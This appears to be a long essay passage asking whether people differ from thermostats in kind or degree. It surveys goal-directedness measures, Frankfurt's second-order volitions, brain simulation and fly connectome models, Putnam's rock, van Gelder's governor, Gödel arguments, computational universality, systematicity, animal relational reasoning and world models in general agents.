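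It is hard to tell from a system's behaviour how far its light cone extends. A squirrel that buries nuts in October may be working towards a meal in January, or only towards getting the nuts underground. MacDermott and colleagues proved that when a system's choices are connected to a later event only through a nearer one, the system will score at least as high for goal-directedness towards the nearer event as towards the later one. If burying nuts is like this, the squirrel's score won't show whether its light cone lasts an afternoon or a whole winter. Chis-Ciure and Levin's figures for how far ahead a system looks don't settle such cases either. The figure is about one step for the amoeba and about 22,000 for the flatworm, but the flatworm's figure is only the number of seconds in the six hours that its stem cells spend in one stage of division.

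Levin's axis of persuadability is a different measure, which ranks systems from clocks to people by how their behaviour can be changed. A system's place on it depends on how much control someone gains for a given amount of effort and knowledge. People can train a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts without knowing anything about its brain, but nobody could produce the same behaviour by controlling its neurons one at a time.

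This axis is useful to anyone who wants to change what a system does, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, yet it belongs near the thermostat on this axis because nobody could train it with rewards or argue it out of a move. A gullible person is also easier to persuade than a stubborn expert. The main stages on the axis (having a target, learning from rewards and following an argument) look more like separate abilities than amounts of one ability.

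### Wanting to want something

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed another way human aims are special. Many animals want things, but people also have wants about their own wants. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also wish they didn't want it.

Frankfurt thought that wanting to have a desire was not quite enough, because you can want a desire without wanting to act on it. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* gives his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand it. The psychologist wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it. Frankfurt reserved the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. He called a creature without second-order volitions a wanton.

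The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *frankfurt ii* compare two addicts. One craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. The other is a wanton, who may both want the drug and want to avoid it but doesn't care which desire they act on. Both may take the drug. A wanton can also reason carefully about how to get it, so Frankfurt's distinction isn't about skill in reaching goals. The distinction also concerns free will, which people exercise, according to a Pomona College course page on Frankfurt, when they bring the desire they act on into line with the one they want to act on. The first addict fails to do this, and the wanton can't do it because they have no preference about which desire to act on.

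An engineer could easily imitate part of this structure by adding a second controller that monitors the heating bill and turns the thermostat down whenever the bill gets too high. The whole system would then regulate its own target temperature as well as the temperature of the room. Levin gives a similar human example, in which someone who wants a healthier metabolism locks the fridge at night and puts the keys where they will be too lazy to look for them at midnight.

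Unlike the controller, the person recognises the midnight hunger as their own, weighs reasons for and against giving in to it, and may decide that the diet was a silly idea. The controller measures only a bill, so it can't tell a change of target from any other way of saving money. If second-order volitions need only one control loop on top of another, a heating system can have them, and they don't set people far apart. If they also require a system to recognise and judge its own motives, then people have an aim that depends on a further ability. The second reading is closer to Frankfurt's addicts, and it makes his distinction a poor example of a difference in aims alone.

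The MIT notes also question Frankfurt's definition of a person, since an adult with no second-order volitions would still seem to be a person. Frankfurt identifies a real difference in kind, but it may not be the difference between persons and non-persons.

### Whether aims can vary independently of competence

A system's capability and its goals can vary independently, within limits. Turning the dial from 18 to 22 degrees changes what a thermostat works towards without making it any more capable. Of two equally good cooks, one may want to run a restaurant and the other just to feed a family. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method from Tom Everitt and colleagues that relies on this independence. Everitt's team first measures what an agent can do in controlled conditions. They then work out how well something with those abilities could do on a new task, and compare this with how well the agent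 actually does. A shortfall suggests that the agent isn't fully using its abilities for that goal.

The size of a goal can also vary without much change in competence. Suppose engineers built a huge sunshade in space, with a device that opened or closed it according to the Earth's average temperature. The device's light cone would cover a planet, but its control rule could be as simple as a thermostat's. Deep Blue was far more capable than this device, but its goals never extended beyond a chessboard.

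A system can reliably pursue only what it can detect, directly or through something correlated with it. Suppose a householder wants the heater to warm a cold house when somebody is home and stay off when nobody is. Somebody is home half the time, regardless of the temperature, and the thermostat cannot detect people. It turns the heater on whenever the house is cold, which is right half the time. Its score for this goal is zero by MacDermott and colleagues' measure, because no rule it could follow would do better than any other. The thermostat therefore needs a new ability before it can have this aim. If it gets a motion sensor and uses it perfectly, its score rises to 0.69.

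If somebody is home 80% of the time, however, the thermostat without the sensor also scores 0.69, because the best it can do is heat every time. So a system can serve an aim it can't register, as long as that aim usually coincides with one it can. It fails to serve that aim when the two differ, for example when the family goes on holiday and the heater keeps running.

Levin's account of cancer suggests that something similar happens in living cells. Cells in a healthy body exchange electrical signals with their neighbours and together maintain whole organs. A cell that loses contact with the others can no longer detect the state of the organ, and goes back to looking after itself, dividing and moving to wherever conditions are best. In tadpoles, changing the voltage of certain cells made normal pigment cells spread like cancer, with no change to their genes. An opposite change in voltage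 stopped human cancer genes from causing their usual tumours. These experiments show that electrical signals affect cancer, and they fit the idea that what a cell can work for depends on what it can detect. They don't prove that the cells' goals have shrunk, since a biologist could describe the same changes without mentioning goals.

Turning a thermostat's dial can't give it the aim of sparing a friend a nasty surprise. An engineer would first have to build a device that could recognise the friend, predict what would upset them and think of a way to prevent it. That device would be much more capable than a thermostat even before it helped anyone, which is a problem for the claim that people and thermostats differ only in what they aim at.

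## Whether human thinking is physical computation

An engineer who wanted to build a device that could spare a friend a nasty surprise might first ask whether anyone could build such a thing. Many cognitive scientists think so, because they hold that human thinking is itself a physical computation. The argument has three premises:

1. Thinking is something the brain does, and the brain is a physical system.
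2. A computer could simulate whatever a physical system does.
3. What matters for intelligence is how a system's parts affect one another, and a computation can capture that organisation in any material.

If all three are true, a computer with the right program would be as intelligent as a person. Adler would have rejected the first premise, because he thought the brain was necessary but not sufficient for concepts. People who accept that thinking is physical disagree more about the other two.

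### What a computer can simulate

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that a very simple machine, now called a Turing machine, can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure. Their proposal did not cover physical systems such as rivers or brains. The physicist David Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, extended it to physical systems, a claim that philosophers call the physical Church-Turing thesis. In his version, a universal computer working by finite means could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. "Finite means" requires that only a finite part of the machine moves at each step, by a rule that someone could write down. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on its inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original. If the original behaves randomly, the simulation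 must produce the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

Deutsch pointed out that a Turing machine can't perfectly simulate the world as Newton described it. In Newton's physics, a temperature can have any value on a continuous line, and most of those values would take infinitely many digits to write down. A Turing machine starts from a finite string of symbols, so it can only approximate most of them. Deutsch argued that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate every real, finite system, as far as present knowledge of physics goes. It couldn't compute any function that a Turing machine can't, but it would be faster at some tasks.

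An approximate simulation of a brain is probably good enough. Brains work despite constant random variation in their chemistry, so the twentieth decimal place of a voltage is unlikely to affect whether someone gets a joke. Small errors can grow, and a simulated person might eventually order tea where the real one ordered coffee, but random variation in the real person's brain could have had the same effect.

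The second premise could still be false. Deutsch stressed that calculators work only because the laws of physics happen to allow it, and that logic doesn't forbid a device that does more than any Turing machine. For example, it might determine within a fixed time whether any given program will ever stop, which no Turing machine can do for all programs. If the device wrongly classified a program as never stopping, an ordinary computer could reveal the error by running that program until it stopped. Nobody has found a process like this in a brain or anywhere else, although the general postulates of quantum theory don't rule one out.

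### Simulating and computing

A laptop can solve the equation for the invented room and calculate that it has reached 20 degrees, but this doesn't heat a real room. If the laptop simulates a pocket calculator adding 7 and 5, however, it actually adds them and gets 12. The third premise treats thinking as more like adding than heating, in that simulating it would also be doing it.

The premise that human thinking is physical computation is easy to accept if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. If a simulated brain controlled a robot and used it to borrow dry wood from a neighbour, it would have got the wood just as a person does. The premise is harder to accept for anyone who thinks intelligence requires understanding. John Searle's Chinese room argument is meant to show that following a program is never enough for understanding.

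The three premises support the claim that a computer could do what the brain does, but not the claim that the brain itself computes. A computer can simulate a marble rolling in a bowl, but the marble isn't calculating its path. The second premise applies to marbles, boilers and livers as well as brains, so it isn't a reason to call the brain a computer. To show that the brain computes, someone also has to explain how systems that compute differ from systems that a computer can only simulate.

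### A fly's brain on a computer

Neuroscientists have tested how much of an animal's behaviour follows from the organisation of its brain. They can now use electron microscope images to make a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them, for a fruit fly. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, earlier models covered only about 14 or 15% of the fly's neurons and had to infer the connections, so they predicted little about particular cells.

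Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons using a map of about 50 million connections between them. Every model neuron works the same way. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down in proportion to the number of synapses, and it then leaks back towards rest, much as the invented room loses heat to the outdoors. At −45 millivolts the neuron fires and its voltage resets. By these equations, a resting neuron fires if signals arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at once. Shiu and colleagues took nearly all the model's parameters from earlier research, left one free (the strength of a single synapse), and did not train the model to do anything.

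They stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether this activated a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. The motor neuron fired in every simulation with the real connections, but in only 1 of 100 when they shuffled the connection strengths.

They then compared the model with living flies, using light to switch on chosen neurons. The model predicted that 11 of 106 types of neuron would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Four of the other 95 also did. The model was right about 95% of the time, but predicting "no" for every type would have been right 87% of the time. Its record on the 11 positive predictions is more impressive. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding those 106.

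One of the model's predictions was that taste neurons labelled Ir94e inhibit feeding, except when the sugar is strong. This contradicted biologists' belief that these neurons attract flies to weak salt, but experiments on flies confirmed both parts of the prediction.

The model's mistakes also reveal some of what it leaves out. Its neurons are all silent until stimulated, so a neuron that works by suppressing another has nothing to suppress. The model failed for a neuron called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides, chemical messengers that the wiring diagram doesn't include.

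### From a brain to a body

In 2025 and 2026, researchers and hobbyists connected fly connectomes to simulated bodies, robots and video games. Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a single chip that runs a network of about 166,700 fly neurons. It is harder to tell what the wiring contributes. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), for example, uses the connectome as the structure of a controller that learns to move the body, so the controller's performance comes partly from training.

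The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* shows how misleading such results can be. Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video of the brain controlling a virtual body. Two weeks later, other researchers used deep learning to make a network based on a worm's connectome control a fly's body. Because a network based on a worm's wiring can be trained to do this, a moving virtual fly is poor evidence that anyone has captured a fly's brain. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined a video of a fly connectome playing a virtual-reality rhythm game. The video's maker had said that the model was overtrained on one music track and barely used its visual input. Mineault concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly.

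Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, avoided this problem by training nothing. They built a network of 172,433 neurons from a fly's brain and nerve cord, kept the figures that Shiu and colleagues had used, and put it in a simulated body. One fixed rule turned smells and approaching objects into activity in sensory neurons, and another turned the activity of motor neurons into leg movements. Twenty simulated flies then searched nine walled arenas for 32 sources of odour:

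| Version of the fly | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Each neuron's partners shuffled | 18% |
| Mushroom body disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| Same leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The shuffled network kept each neuron's number of connections, and whether those connections excited or inhibited, but it failed because the wrong neurons were connected. The replayed commands had worked on one journey but failed on the next because, without the senses, nothing corrected them. The timer that ran a heater half the time, whatever the weather, failed for the same reason.

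The result for the mushroom body, a region that insects use to learn about smells, is less informative because the rule for moving the legs takes part of its steering directly from that region. An odour activates 5 to 10% of the main cells in a real fly's mushroom body, but it activated 68% of them in the model, and most kept firing after the odour had gone. Minnick and colleagues could bring the figure into the real range only by weakening one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. They also tested 15 pathways with known roles, and seven met criteria they had set in advance. The signal for an escape jump reached the right neuron in the brain but went no further, because in a living fly it crosses an electrical junction that the connectome doesn't record.

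These studies support the third premise. The model neurons have no shape, no metabolism and only very simple chemistry, yet their connections are enough to predict which cells trigger feeding. But some of what the models leave out also affects behaviour, so the organisation that matters includes more than the wiring. Nobody has mapped all the connections in a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons.

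### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam helped to found functionalism in the 1960s by comparing mental states to the states of a computer. In 1988 he argued that the comparison was empty, because every ordinary object carries out every program of a certain kind. His proof concerns finite automata without inputs. A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a rule for which comes next, and a traffic light on a fixed schedule is a simple example. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the proof with an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and a system such as a rock from 12:00 to 12:07:

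1. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings constantly affect it in slightly different ways. Call the states it passes through in the first minute s1, those in the second minute s2, and so on up to s7.
2. Define a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and b as "s2 or s4 or s6".
3. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If a stands for A and b for B, it has done what the automaton does.

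Other groupings would make the same rock carry out any other program of this kind. The philosopher Oron Shagrir notes that Searle similarly claimed the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor. If running the right program is enough for a mind, then rocks and walls seem to have minds.

The grouping, rather than the physical system, may be supplying the computation. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that the list 1, 2, 3 and so on would do just as well as a rock, because the mapping only lists the steps of the computation. The worm in the fly's body has a similar problem, because training can supply what the wiring lacks.

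Chalmers made the objection more precise. The rock only happened to go through those states. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock would have entered other states, which might not have fitted the pattern. A program also specifies what would happen from states it doesn't reach on a particular run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those. Chalmers required that a system implementing a program *would* make every transition in the program, however it got into the earlier state.

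Chalmers then found that a rock could meet his own requirement if it contained a clock, which goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each setting of the dial can stand for a different starting state, and the clock supplies the states that follow. Any object with these two parts carries out every automaton that takes no inputs. Chalmers concluded that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because from any starting point they can follow only one path. Similarly, a videotape of someone's life shows the right events in the right order but can't respond to anything that happens while it plays.

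What a thermostat does next depends on the temperature, but responding to inputs is not quite enough to determine which computation an object carries out. If a device has a dial and keeps a record of every input, it counts as carrying out every automaton with the same outward behaviour. Such a device that answers 0 to every number would also count as working out whether each number is prime and then answering 0 regardless. Chalmers therefore required the parts of a computation to correspond to separate regions of the object, which must affect one another as the program specifies. Very few objects meet this condition for a complicated program. The fly network with shuffled partners had as many neurons and connections as the original, but its parts affected one another differently.

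Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker version of Putnam's result: for a limited time, every open system goes through the same steps as an automaton on one particular run. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that a computation produces conscious experience, because it is hard to see how events that never happen could affect what someone feels now. It is a smaller problem for intelligence, which depends largely on what a system would do in other circumstances. The frog is cleverer than the bubbles because it would find another way out if it were trapped under a jar, whether or not anyone traps it.

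Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation, holds that a system computes if its function is to transform signals by a rule that depends only on certain differences between them, not on what they are made of. A rock has no such function. A stomach's function is to digest food, which isn't computation because it depends on the food's chemistry. A thermostat's control unit computes a little by this definition, but the boiler it controls doesn't. Piccinini argues that brains compute too, because much of what matters about a nerve signal is when and how often neurons fire, which other materials could reproduce.

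That is the best available explanation of why brains compute and marbles don't, but it may not always settle *which* computation a system carries out. If a circuit gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high, it computes "and" if high means true, but "or" if low means true. Shagrir argues that one system can implement several complex automata at once, which is awkward for the view that each automaton of the right sort has a mind of its own.

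### The steam-engine governor

In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested that the brain might be more like James Watt's governor than like a computer. The governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve a little. If the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

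*Dynamics and Decomposition*, by Bechtel, recounts how van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary one that computes. The imaginary one would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the target, calculate a change in steam pressure, adjust the valve and start again. Watt's governor has no such steps. The engine moves the governor's arms while the arms adjust the engine, and equations for continuous change describe the whole process. Van Gelder concluded that the governor neither computes nor represents anything, and that thinking might work in the same way.

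The mathematics makes it hard to deny that the governor represents something. At a steady speed, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical where

cos θ = g / (l × ω²)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. If the arms are 30 centimetres long, they settle at about 34 degrees when the spindle turns 60 times a minute, and at about 53 degrees when it turns 70 times. Once the arms are off the vertical, each steady speed produces a different angle, and the valve responds to that angle.

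In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, the philosopher William Bechtel argued that this is enough for the angle to represent the speed. Van Gelder had objected that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. Bechtel replied that they don't need the word, because their explanation already includes the three elements of a representation: the thing represented (the speed), a carrier of information about it (the angle) and a user of that information (the valve). The angle can also misrepresent the speed. If a hinge rusts and the arms stick at 34 degrees, the valve will stay open while the engine races.

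Van Gelder also thought the relationship between the arms' angle and the engine's speed was too subtle to count as representation, since the arms take time to move and their angle lags behind the speed as the engine accelerates. But a thermometer also lags behind the temperature, and it still shows whether a room is cold. Bechtel is right that the angle represents the speed, though this doesn't show that the governor computes. Van Gelder may still be right that it doesn't compute as a digital computer does, with separate steps and symbols.

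This barely weakens the original argument, because a computer can simulate the governor to any desired accuracy. The fly models are also equations for continuous change, and they run on digital computers. Van Gelder's example is a stronger objection to the claim that the brain is already a digital computer. It also shows that the organisation in the third premise has to include timing, because a simulated governor running at a tenth of the proper speed could not control a real engine.

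### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 proves that people are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. For any system F of axioms and mechanical rules that is strong enough for arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it.

If F proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, because F can check proofs. But G is the statement that F has no proof of G, so F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G, which means G is true.

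Lucas applied this to people. If a mathematician were a machine, some system F would prove exactly the statements that the mathematician could. But the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, which F can't prove. So the mathematician is not that machine, and the same reasoning rules out every other machine. Penrose concluded that physics must contain a process that no computer can simulate, not that the mind is immaterial. He suggested that a future theory of quantum gravity would describe this process. He therefore accepted the first premise and rejected the second.

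The standard reply, which Putnam gave in 1960, is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, G is true. F can prove that too, so the mathematician has not yet proved anything the machine can't. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must know that F is consistent. But F has to produce everything this person could ever prove, and nobody could write such a system down, let alone prove it consistent. Experts have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms on which Gottlob Frege had been building arithmetic for years.

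Lucas answered that an inconsistent machine would assert anything, including that two and two make five, and that people don't do this. But an inconsistent machine would do this only if it drew every conclusion it could. People often hold conflicting beliefs without noticing, and a machine could do the same.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave another reply, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude that other people have a mental power he lacks. Any reasoner, human or machine, is badly placed to establish some truths about itself. Lucas's argument therefore gives little reason to doubt that a computer could simulate a mathematician.

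### What follows if the argument succeeds

If all three premises are true, the arrangement of matter would explain every difference between a person and a thermostat, so none of those differences would be radical in Adler's sense. The two could still be different kinds of physical mechanism, since that category is broad enough to include a marble in a bowl.

Even a network made of identical parts can have thresholds. Minnick and colleagues changed only how fast the sugar sensors fired in their simulated fly. The motor neuron for feeding stayed silent when the sensors fired 100 times a second or less, but it fired when they reached 200. Similarly, even if a thermostat and a human brain both compute, some human abilities could appear only once a system has enough of the right organisation.

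## General-purpose reasoning as a possible threshold

Some thinkers hold that a system crosses a threshold when it can reason about any subject, instead of doing only the jobs its structure fixes in advance. They disagree about where the threshold lies. It could separate thermostats from programmable computers, or other animals from people. The theory of computation provides the clearest example of such a threshold.

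### A table with six entries

A thermostat that comes on at 19 degrees and goes off at 21 is a finite automaton with two states. It sorts all temperatures into three classes:

| Heater now | Below 19 °C | 19 to 21 °C | Above 21 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | turns on | stays off | stays off |
| On | stays on | stays on | turns off |

These six entries describe everything the thermostat does. Each entry has two possible values, so there are only 64 tables of this size, including one for a thermostat wired backwards and one for a heater stuck on.

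None of the 64 devices can check whether there have been as many warm nights as cold ones. Each device has only two states, so it must be in the same state after at least two of these three histories: one cold night, two cold nights or three cold nights. If one and three cold nights leave it in the same state, and a warm night follows, it will give the same answer in both cases, although the numbers match only in the first. A device with a thousand states fails in the same way on a longer run of cold nights, whereas a person with a pencil can keep a tally until the paper runs out.

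A Turing machine is a finite automaton that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time. Turing showed that one such machine, called universal, can read a description of any other from its tape and simulate it step by step. It can therefore act as a thermostat, tally nights or play chess without any change to its own table of rules. That table can be small. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin published a universal machine with four states and six symbols, which needs at most 24 entries.

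Some machines fall between finite automata and universal machines, but none is partly universal. A finite automaton that can keep notes in a pile and read only the top one can check whether there have been as many warm nights as cold ones, but not whether warm, mild and cold nights have all been equally common. With a second pile, it can make that check and run any program. Further additions may make it faster, but they don't let it compute anything new. Universality therefore has a threshold in the strict sense, with the number of piles as the underlying quantity.

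### Finite brains and universal explainers

No brain or laptop has the unlimited memory of a Turing machine. A laptop with fixed memory is strictly a finite automaton with an enormous number of states, which suggests that it differs from a thermostat only in degree.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) gives a good answer to the objection that people have finite memory and so are only finite automata, as thermostats are. A Turing machine's program is separate from its memory, so adding tape doesn't change the program. Adding memory to a finite automaton means adding states and rewriting its table, which makes it a different machine. People are like the Turing machine in this respect. Someone who can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their head can often do it on paper, without learning any more arithmetic. Extra memory of this kind would not let a thermostat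 do anything new.

But even simple devices can be universal. Many modern thermostats contain a small processor that could run any program if it had enough memory. It runs only one, and the thermostat's owner can't ask it to look for a draught, whereas a person can follow a recipe for a dish they have never heard of. If there is an important threshold here, it is the ability to take up new procedures as needed, and a universal processor isn't enough for that.

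David Deutsch claims in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers". DYEL's *Universal explainers* summarises this as the idea that any human mind could in principle understand or create any explanation that any other could, given enough time and the right knowledge. On this view, people differ in speed, memory and inclination, but not in what they could eventually explain. Fourmilab's review of the book describes the arrival of the human brain as a phase transition, like water boiling.

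*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* derives the claim from the Church-Turing thesis, but the derivation has a gap. The thesis implies that a patient clerk could carry out any program by hand, but not that the clerk could have invented the program or would know what it was for. Finding a good explanation means searching among a vast number of bad ones, and a universal machine may be very bad at that. The claim is also hard to test, because if someone studies general relativity for forty years and never grasps it, Deutsch can reply that they needed more time.

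### Rules that change

Another proposal looks for the line in how a system's rule changes. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, sort systems into three classes:

- Class I systems have no memory and respond only to the present input, like an ordinary resistor.
- Class II systems have a memory but follow a fixed rule. Their example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has already received.
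- Class III systems change their own rule in response to what they have done. In the simulated example, a memristor slowly adjusts its own sensitivity according to its recent activity.

They consider Class III necessary but not sufficient for agency. They put the thermostat in Class I, but they also list the "bang-bang" thermostat, another name for the on-off kind, in Class II. The thermostat in their simulation is really a timer, because it switches between two settings on a fixed timetable, whatever its input. In their view, a system shows a sign of memory when the same input produces different outputs depending on what came before. An on-off thermostat behaves this way between 19 and 21 degrees, so it belongs in Class II. Ashby's homeostat, which rewires itself when its needles stray, belongs in Class III.

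The line between Class II and Class III depends on how someone describes the system. A universal machine fits Class II because its table never changes, but it also fits Class III because it can rewrite the program on its tape and then treat the same input differently. Any Class III system can also be described as Class II by counting its changing rule as part of its memory and the rule for changing it as fixed. Abel and colleagues make agency depend on an observer's frame of reference. Kagan and colleagues object to this, but their own boundary depends on the same kind of choice.

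### Thoughts with reusable parts

A universal machine can run so many programs because they all combine the same few symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thoughts have reusable parts too. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity, and contrasted it with learning a language from a phrase book. A traveller could memorise the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

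Reusable parts also save a great deal of memory. Ten nouns and ten verbs make 1,000 sentences of the form "John loves Mary", if the same noun can appear twice in a sentence. An eleventh noun adds 210 more. A phrase book would need a separate entry for each sentence.

The parts must also be in the right arrangement. Suppose a mind stored its belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally as an unordered list: John and Bill do something, Mary and Sally have something done to them, and there is some loving and some hating. The same list fits the belief that John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally. A thermostat's states have no parts to arrange. One of the three beliefs that McCarthy attributed to it is "the room is too cold", and the device couldn't reuse any part of that belief to think that the boiler is too cold. Because it has no parts to recombine, the thermostat differs from a human mind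 in kind.

Fodor and Pylyshyn were attacking connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. *Systematicity redux* sets out their argument as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematic thought, it is a poor theory of the mind. If it explains systematic thought by having networks carry out operations on sentence-like symbols, then the networks are only a way of building the symbol system that Fodor and Pylyshyn already believed in. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that researchers had already tried several times to put structured representations into networks, so structure couldn't be what divided the two sides.

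### Relations between relations

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that animals' thinking is systematic too, which would put their threshold well below people. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued for a threshold between people and all other living species. They accept that animals learn about relations they can perceive, but argue that only people compare relations between things that look nothing alike. Preschool children, for example, understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse.

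In the standard test, an animal sees two icons that are either identical or different, and has to choose another pair with the same relation. Baboons and people both learned a version with 16 icons in each display. When the sample they had to match was cut to two icons, people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well if the two icons were identical, but fell to chance if they differed.

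Penn and colleagues think the baboons were judging the amount of variety in the icons. Measured as entropy, variety is 4 bits for sixteen different icons, 1 bit for two different icons, and zero for any number of identical ones. Two different icons are therefore hard to tell from two identical ones by variety alone. If they are right, the baboon compares the variety it sees with a standard, much as a thermostat does with temperature, and needs no concept of sameness.

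A chimpanzee called Sarah seemed to do better. She judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. But later tests with shapes showed that she was counting how many features had changed and ignoring which ones, so she treated a change of colour and shape the same as a change of size and filling. When Penn and colleagues wrote, nobody had replicated the padlock test.

Louis Herman and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal, describing a dolphin, Akeakamai, that had learned to follow three-gesture instructions to take one object to another. When they added gestures for the objects' locations, making strings of four or five, she carried out the new instructions correctly on the first trial. This is good evidence of systematic thinking in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, but weaker evidence that she could compare two relations, because each instruction asked for only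 one.

Another reply described monkeys that learned to report whether icons were the same or different, and did just as well when the display shrank from six icons to two. These monkeys failed the matching test over thousands of trials, though chimpanzees have passed it with pairs. If matching required only a sense of variety, they should have passed. So there seems to be a step between monkeys and chimpanzees, in addition to any step between chimpanzees and people.

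Elizabeth Hallinan and Valerie Kuhlmeier pointed to children, who before the age of three struggle to find a toy in a room after watching someone hide a miniature toy in a scale model of it. Three-year-olds can find the toy if each hiding place looks different. By five, children can find it even when the hiding places look identical and they have only position to go by. Chimpanzees do roughly as well as three-year-olds, though in one study two of the seven did better than chance even when the hiding places looked alike.

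In a note, Penn and colleagues concede that all differences in biology are ultimately matters of degree, and that gaps between species exist largely because the intermediates have died out. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) attributes the apparent gap entirely to extinction. Edward Wasserman asked whether Penn and colleagues could "have it both ways", since they argue for a difference in kind and then describe it as one of degree. Both descriptions could be true if a gradual change had crossed a threshold. But Penn and colleagues would need to show that some ability is wholly absent on one side, and the children's partial successes count against that, so the difference looks more like a large one of degree.

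Marc Tomlinson and Bradley Love built a computer model of such a gradual change. It compares each new scene with remembered ones and shifts its attention from features, such as red, to relations, such as redder. With a partial shift, it reproduces the behaviour of pigeons and infants. To model older children and adults, however, they often had to add relations between relations. The shift of attention is continuous, but the model doesn't explain where these added relations come from.

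### Goals that take many steps

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, looked for the line in what a system can achieve. "World model" has become a loose term, which according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also covers programs that generate video. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly, for a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They proved that an agent must carry such a model under these conditions:

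- The environment has a finite number of states, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The chances of moving between states don't change over time.
- The agent sees the current state, has at least two actions to choose from and doesn't act at random.
- It accepts any goal of up to n steps, where n is more than 1, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. (If δ is 0.1, it does at least 90% as well.)

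If P is the true chance of some change, anyone who can set the agent goals and watch what it does can estimate P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose a match lights damp wood 30% of the time, but the experimenter doesn't know this. In each bet, the agent must strike ten matches. It wins if it raises its left hand first and then lights the wood at most r times, or if it raises its right hand first and then lights the wood more than r times. An ideal agent raises its right hand if r is 2 or less and its left if r is 3 or more, because three successes is the middle result. An experimenter who sees it switch at 3 can infer that a match's chance of lighting the wood is between about 26% and 35%. With a hundred matches, the range narrows to about one percentage point.

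Richens and colleagues also tested less capable agents, which they trained in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals but did well on average, and the researchers still recovered accurate models of the world from them. The models' error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

They also proved that an agent whose goals all concern the next step does not need a model. To get the best immediate result, it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely that action is to work. A thermostat is in much the same position. "Heater on when cold" is the right rule whether the heater warms the room 60% of the time or 99%, so nobody can learn the figure by watching the thermostat. The only new goal it accepts is a new temperature. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) describes the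 computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's scheme of five kinds of agent. A thermostat is the lowest kind, a "simple reflex agent", and a robot taxi that compares routes before setting off is two or three levels higher.

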